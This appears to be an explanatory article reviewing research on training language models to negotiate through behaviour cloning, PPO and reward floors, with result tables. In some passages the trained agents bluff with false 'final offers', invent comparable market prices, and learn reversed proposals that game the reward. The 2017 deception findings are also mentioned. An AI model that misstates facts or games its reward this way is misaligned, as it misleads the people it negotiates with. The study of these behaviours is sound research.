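| Objective | Partner | Average reward | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Copy of the model | 0.4 → 5.8 | 6.8% → 96.4% |
| Original | People | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13.3% → 76.5% |
| Cooperative | Copy of the model | 0.7 → 12.1 | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Cooperative | People | 4.6 → 11.6 | 32.7% → 64.0% |

The last row combines figures from two stages of training. The reward with people peaked at 11.6 before the tenth round, while the 64.0% is from the tenth. The two figures can't both come from the same stage, because even perfect deals in 64% of games would give an average reward of only about 9.6.

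Although people had no conflict of interest with the cooperative model, they failed to reach agreement with it more often than with the model trained on the original game. Some people didn't read the cooperative model's long messages in full and then entered the wrong split.

### Where the fourteenfold gain starts

Liao and colleagues report that training raised scores 14- to 17-fold, but from a low baseline. Before this training, GPT-3.5 playing against itself reached a valid agreement in 6.8% of games, partly because it invented items, lost track of its own values and submitted proposals that didn't match the conversation.

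In the original game, agreement with a copy rose 14.2-fold and the average score rose about 14.5-fold, so the score per completed deal barely changed, at roughly 6 points. In the cooperative game, agreement rose 13.4-fold and the score rose 17.3-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.3 came from better deals.

The filter helps explain this. When the average score was 0.4, almost any completed deal was above average, so the first round mostly taught the model how to complete a game. Later rounds had a higher threshold, but they didn't teach it to bargain better with people. Across rounds, the correlation between the amount of training and scores with people was 0.29, but it was −0.04 without the failed games.

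A fairer starting point is a model that can already play by the rules. Liao and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-3.5 on 300 successful human games, after which it scored 5.3 points against itself and 4.8 against people. Two rounds of filtered behaviour cloning raised each score by less than a fifth, to 6.2 and 5.7. Both scores fell slightly after a third round. Without training on the game, GPT-4 averaged 4.3 against itself.

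The model reached agreement with people 76.5% of the time, the same rate as the 2017 imitation model, although the rules differed. These workers also had more reason to accept a poor offer, because they earned 20 cents for every point. In training, long arguments between the two copies of the model were more likely to end without a deal, so the filter removed many of them.

### Fewer words and a reversed proposal

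As training went on, the models trained on the original game held shorter conversations and used fewer different words. In the cooperative game, conversations grew longer and the vocabulary stayed the same size or grew, perhaps because players gained by sharing everything they knew. Whether this training method narrows a model's language can therefore depend on the reward. The narrowing in the original game did not seem to lower scores much.

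Liao and colleagues also had GPT-4 look for messages that misstated the player's values, proposed an impossible split or contradicted the agreement. In the original game, the share of such messages fell from 27% to 6% after training. The researchers contrast this drop with the deception reported in 2017, but many of the untrained model's false statements were probably errors, so the drop doesn't show that training discourages useful lies.

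Few of the strictly competitive games ended with a positive reward, so the researchers also kept those that ended in a valid agreement with a reward of zero. The model learned to submit the items its opponent should receive instead of its own. Agreement between copies of the model rose, because two copies that both reverse their proposals can still match. The model didn't improve in games with GPT-4, and in preliminary tests about 95% of its games with people failed.

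The reversed proposals account for only part of that failure rate. Under this objective, a player who would finish behind does better by making no deal, because no deal scores zero and finishing behind scores below zero. But the reversal resembles the codes that worried researchers in 2017, even though the model still wrote in English.

### A small model that learned to refuse

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to represent a user. Their system, SocialRL, covers six tasks, including Deal or No Deal and CraigslistBargain. In CaSiNo, two campers divide three packages each of food, water and firewood, and each camper needs some of these goods more than others. In Job Interview, a worker and a recruiter negotiate salary, days off, position, workplace and company.

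The researchers trained a separate model for each task with proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward from the conversation so far. Updates favour words that lead to a better result than the critic predicted. This prediction replaces the running average used in 2017. For price haggling, they first trained the model to imitate example negotiations, because it almost never tried a low opening offer on its own.

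For tasks with several goods, they bend the reward around a reference result:

$$r=\frac{\sigma\!\left(\frac{z-m}{0.2}\right)-\sigma\!\left(\frac{-m}{0.2}\right)}{\sigma\!\left(\frac{1-m}{0.2}\right)-\sigma\!\left(\frac{-m}{0.2}\right)},\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here z is the model's share of its maximum score, and m is the share it would get from a good, fair deal in that scenario. In Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo, m comes from the deal that is best for the model among the Pareto-optimal deals in which neither side would prefer the other's items. The reward runs from 0 to 1 and rises fastest near m.

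The curve changes when a model should hold out for a better deal. Suppose m is 0.6 in a ten-point game, and the model can take 3 points or risk getting nothing by demanding 6. If the reward were the number of points, the demand would need to succeed more than half the time. On this curve, the reward is 0.16 for 3 points and 0.54 for 6, so a 30% chance of success is enough. The reward therefore encourages the model to refuse poor offers, while still scoring every deal at least as high as no deal.

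The table compares average rewards on scenarios kept out of training.

| Task | Untrained model | Trained on that task | GPT-5.5, no extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.665 |
| CaSiNo | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.559 |
| Job Interview | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.590 |
| CraigslistBargain | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.746 |

Because of the curve, 0.656 doesn't mean 6.56 points. Hua and colleagues don't name the models that played the other side, and they report no test with people.

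In Deal or No Deal, the untrained model sometimes repeated nearly the same split until its partner walked away. At other times it gave in after one refusal. In one game, hats and balls were worth 5 each to it and books were worth nothing, but it accepted a deal that gave it only a book. Explicit refusals made up at most 3% of the untrained models' moves. After training, they rose to about 14% in Deal or No Deal and 20% in Job Interview, and they usually came with a counter-offer or an explanation.

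Although the reinforced model refused more often, only 0.5% of its Deal or No Deal games ended without a deal, compared with 4.5% for a version trained by imitation alone. Hua and colleagues don't give the untrained model's rate. Because the partner could leave, the reinforced model's low rate is evidence against stubbornness, at least with these partners.

Haggling skill didn't carry over well to trading. The model trained on CraigslistBargain scored 0.447 in Job Interview, below the untrained model's 0.479. It also scored slightly lower than the untrained model in Deal or No Deal. Training on Job Interview raised the average score in both Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo.

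### Firm words and actual concessions

The trained models also began to describe their offers as firm, final or non-negotiable. Hua and colleagues call the resulting style "polite commitment". The table gives the share of messages that contained each kind of language before and after training.

| Task | Commitment language | Courteous language |
|---|---|---|
| CaSiNo | 1% → 11% | 16% → 59% |
| CraigslistBargain | 3% → 23% | 53% → 51% |
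| Job Interview | 2% → 43% | 35% → 40% |
| Deal or No Deal | 2% → 2% | 8% → 36% |

These shares don't show how often one message was both firm and polite. In Job Interview, the 43% and the 40% could be entirely different messages. The 43% comes from a model that learned by imitation before reinforcement, whereas the Job Interview score in the earlier table is for a model trained by reinforcement alone. For CraigslistBargain, the paper gives a second figure for commitment language, 13.3%, without explaining the difference.

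Deal or No Deal is an exception that shows a negotiator can become firmer without saying so. Its model improved and refused more often without using more commitment language.

Whether polite commitment is hard bargaining depends on what the model does after its partner refuses. CraigslistBargain provides the best evidence. For an item listed at $275 with a buyer's target of $209, the average offers would be:

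| Buyer | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 |
| Imitation only | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 |

The reinforced buyer raises its offer by almost $100, more than either of the others, so it doesn't stick to one demand regardless of what the seller says. But it gets the maximum reward for any price at or below its target, so almost none of those concessions reduce its reward. The later averages also cover only negotiations that lasted that long.

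The buyer's reward averaged 0.583, so it didn't always get its full target. It could have lost the rest by conceding further or by failing to reach a deal. Hua and colleagues don't report an agreement rate for this task, so we can't tell which.

Firm language would reflect a sound use of reservation values if the stated limits were real. In CraigslistBargain they mostly can't be, because the buyer gets zero reward for a timeout and does better than that at any price below the full listing price, where the reward also reaches zero. A "final offer" well below the listing price is therefore a bluff. In CaSiNo, the trained model protects its most valuable item by insisting that it needs at least two packages of food. This is a real limit only if one package plus everything else on offer would be worse than no deal.

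Training taught the CraigslistBargain model one good habit, keeping its target private. The untrained buyer mentioned its target in 52.7% of messages, and imitation cut that to 1.0%. Imitation also taught the model to cite the prices of comparable goods, although it had no information about them. Hua and colleagues list these invented prices as a limitation. Unlike a bluff about the model's own limit, an invented market price is a false claim about the goods that a person could check.

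The evidence therefore weighs against hard bargaining in Deal or No Deal, where refusals rose and failures were rare. For CaSiNo and Job Interview, the agreement rate, the partner's score and the size of the next concession after a firm message would help decide the question, but Hua and colleagues report none of these.

### High openings and predicted reactions

Tabacof and Joglekar found that sellers in contract negotiations also opened high and conceded later. At the tripled learning rate, their 12-billion-parameter seller named contract terms in its first message in 76.6% of negotiations, up from 2.4%, and the 31-billion-parameter seller did so in 99.7%, up from 26.0%. Those opening packages would have scored about 0.75 out of 1, and the final deals scored about 0.13 less. Despite these concessions, most of the sellers' gain over the untrained models came from terms on which the two sides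 had opposite interests.

Openings also had a strong effect in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, where final agreements depended on them much more than on what each side valued. Filling in a planning form before each message made the models' moves look more strategic, but it did not make the deals more efficient.

Hua and colleagues found that predicting the partner's next move matters more than identifying its preferences. Their untrained model identified preferences correctly 62% of the time and predicted the next move correctly about 54% of the time. Asking it to write out both predictions lowered its average score from 0.454 to 0.353. After training on GPT-5.2's negotiations, it averaged 0.500 if the training data included only the actions and 0.546 if it also included GPT-5.2's written predictions. Trained versions that predicted the next move better tended to score higher, but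 knowing preferences better made little difference. An agent that expects its partner to walk away has a reason to change its demand, while knowing the partner's preferences doesn't tell it when the partner will leave.

### When any deal counts as a success

A model can also learn to agree too readily. If failing earns zero and every deal earns something, a poor deal looks good by comparison when most other attempts fail. *The Art of Saying No*, an anonymous manuscript submitted to the language-technology conference EMNLP, proposes a remedy. No version with named authors appears to have come out, so its results are provisional.

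The manuscript starts from the idea of a BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, which is what a negotiator will do if the talks fail. It sets a utility floor τ and penalises deals below it:

$$R=\begin{cases}\rho & \text{for a deal with }\rho\ge\tau\\ -\gamma & \text{for a deal with }\rho<\tau\\ 0 & \text{for no deal}\end{cases}$$

Here ρ is the agent's share of its maximum score. With τ at 0.4 and γ at 0.5, a 3-point deal in Deal or No Deal gets a reward of −0.5, and a 4-point deal gets 0.4. The comparison model got a reward of ρ for any deal, like the price-haggling buyer that Liu and colleagues trained. Both models started from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 and trained against a frozen copy of it. The floor applied only when the agents were dividing several goods.

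The table shows agreement rates and average shares of the maximum score. The shares appear to cover completed deals only, so multiplying them by the agreement rates gives the overall scores.

| Task and partner | Any deal rewarded: agreement, share | Overall (calculated) | With floor: agreement, share | Overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal, Qwen3 | 90%, 0.55 | 0.50 | 78%, 0.70 | 0.55 |
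| Deal or No Deal, GPT-5.4 | 98%, 0.57 | 0.56 | 87%, 0.72 | 0.63 |
| CaSiNo, Qwen3 | 78%, 0.58 | 0.45 | 76%, 0.58 | 0.44 |
| CaSiNo, GPT-5.4 | 96%, 0.50 | 0.48 | 77%, 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Job Interview, Qwen3 | 91%, 0.63 | 0.57 | 83%, 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Job Interview, GPT-5.4 | 98%, 0.54 | 0.53 | 99%, 0.60 | 0.59 |

Rewarding any deal in training did make the model less selective in Deal or No Deal. Its agreement rate with Qwen3 rose from 59% to 90%, and its share per deal fell from 0.67 to 0.55. It still earned more overall than before training, because the extra deals outweighed the worse terms.

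In Deal or No Deal, the floor improved the overall score much less than it improved the terms. In CaSiNo, it did not change the average terms with Qwen3, perhaps because every package has some value to both sides and few deals fall below 0.4. With GPT-5.4, the floor lowered the overall score in CaSiNo. Each model trained only once and played 100 scenarios per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

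Although the reward floor is called a BATNA, these agents have no alternative offer, so the floor trains them to refuse some deals that are worth more to them than failing. If an agent had an alternative worth a share b of its maximum, a reward of ρ − b for a deal and 0 for no deal would match its interests without a jump at the floor. In CaSiNo with GPT-5.4, the model with the floor would do better if b were above about 0.22.

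The agent with the floor rarely walked away. With GPT-5.4, it did so in at most 4% of negotiations, yet 23% of its CaSiNo negotiations failed. *The Art of Saying No* attributes its other failures to loops in which it kept proposing the same terms. Penalising poor deals taught it which offers to refuse, but it often responded to a deadlock by repeating itself, as the 2017 agents had.

A developer can also impose the floor as a rule. *GENEGO*, a 2026 system for negotiations with several issues, records every offer, estimates the partner's priorities and matches the partner's concessions without going below its own walk-away threshold. It averaged 22.0 points, compared with 19.1 for a language model that received only instructions. *GENEGO* identified the partner's top priority on 97% of turns. The comparison doesn't isolate the threshold's contribution. With such a rule, a developer can change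 the limit when a better alternative appears, without retraining the model.
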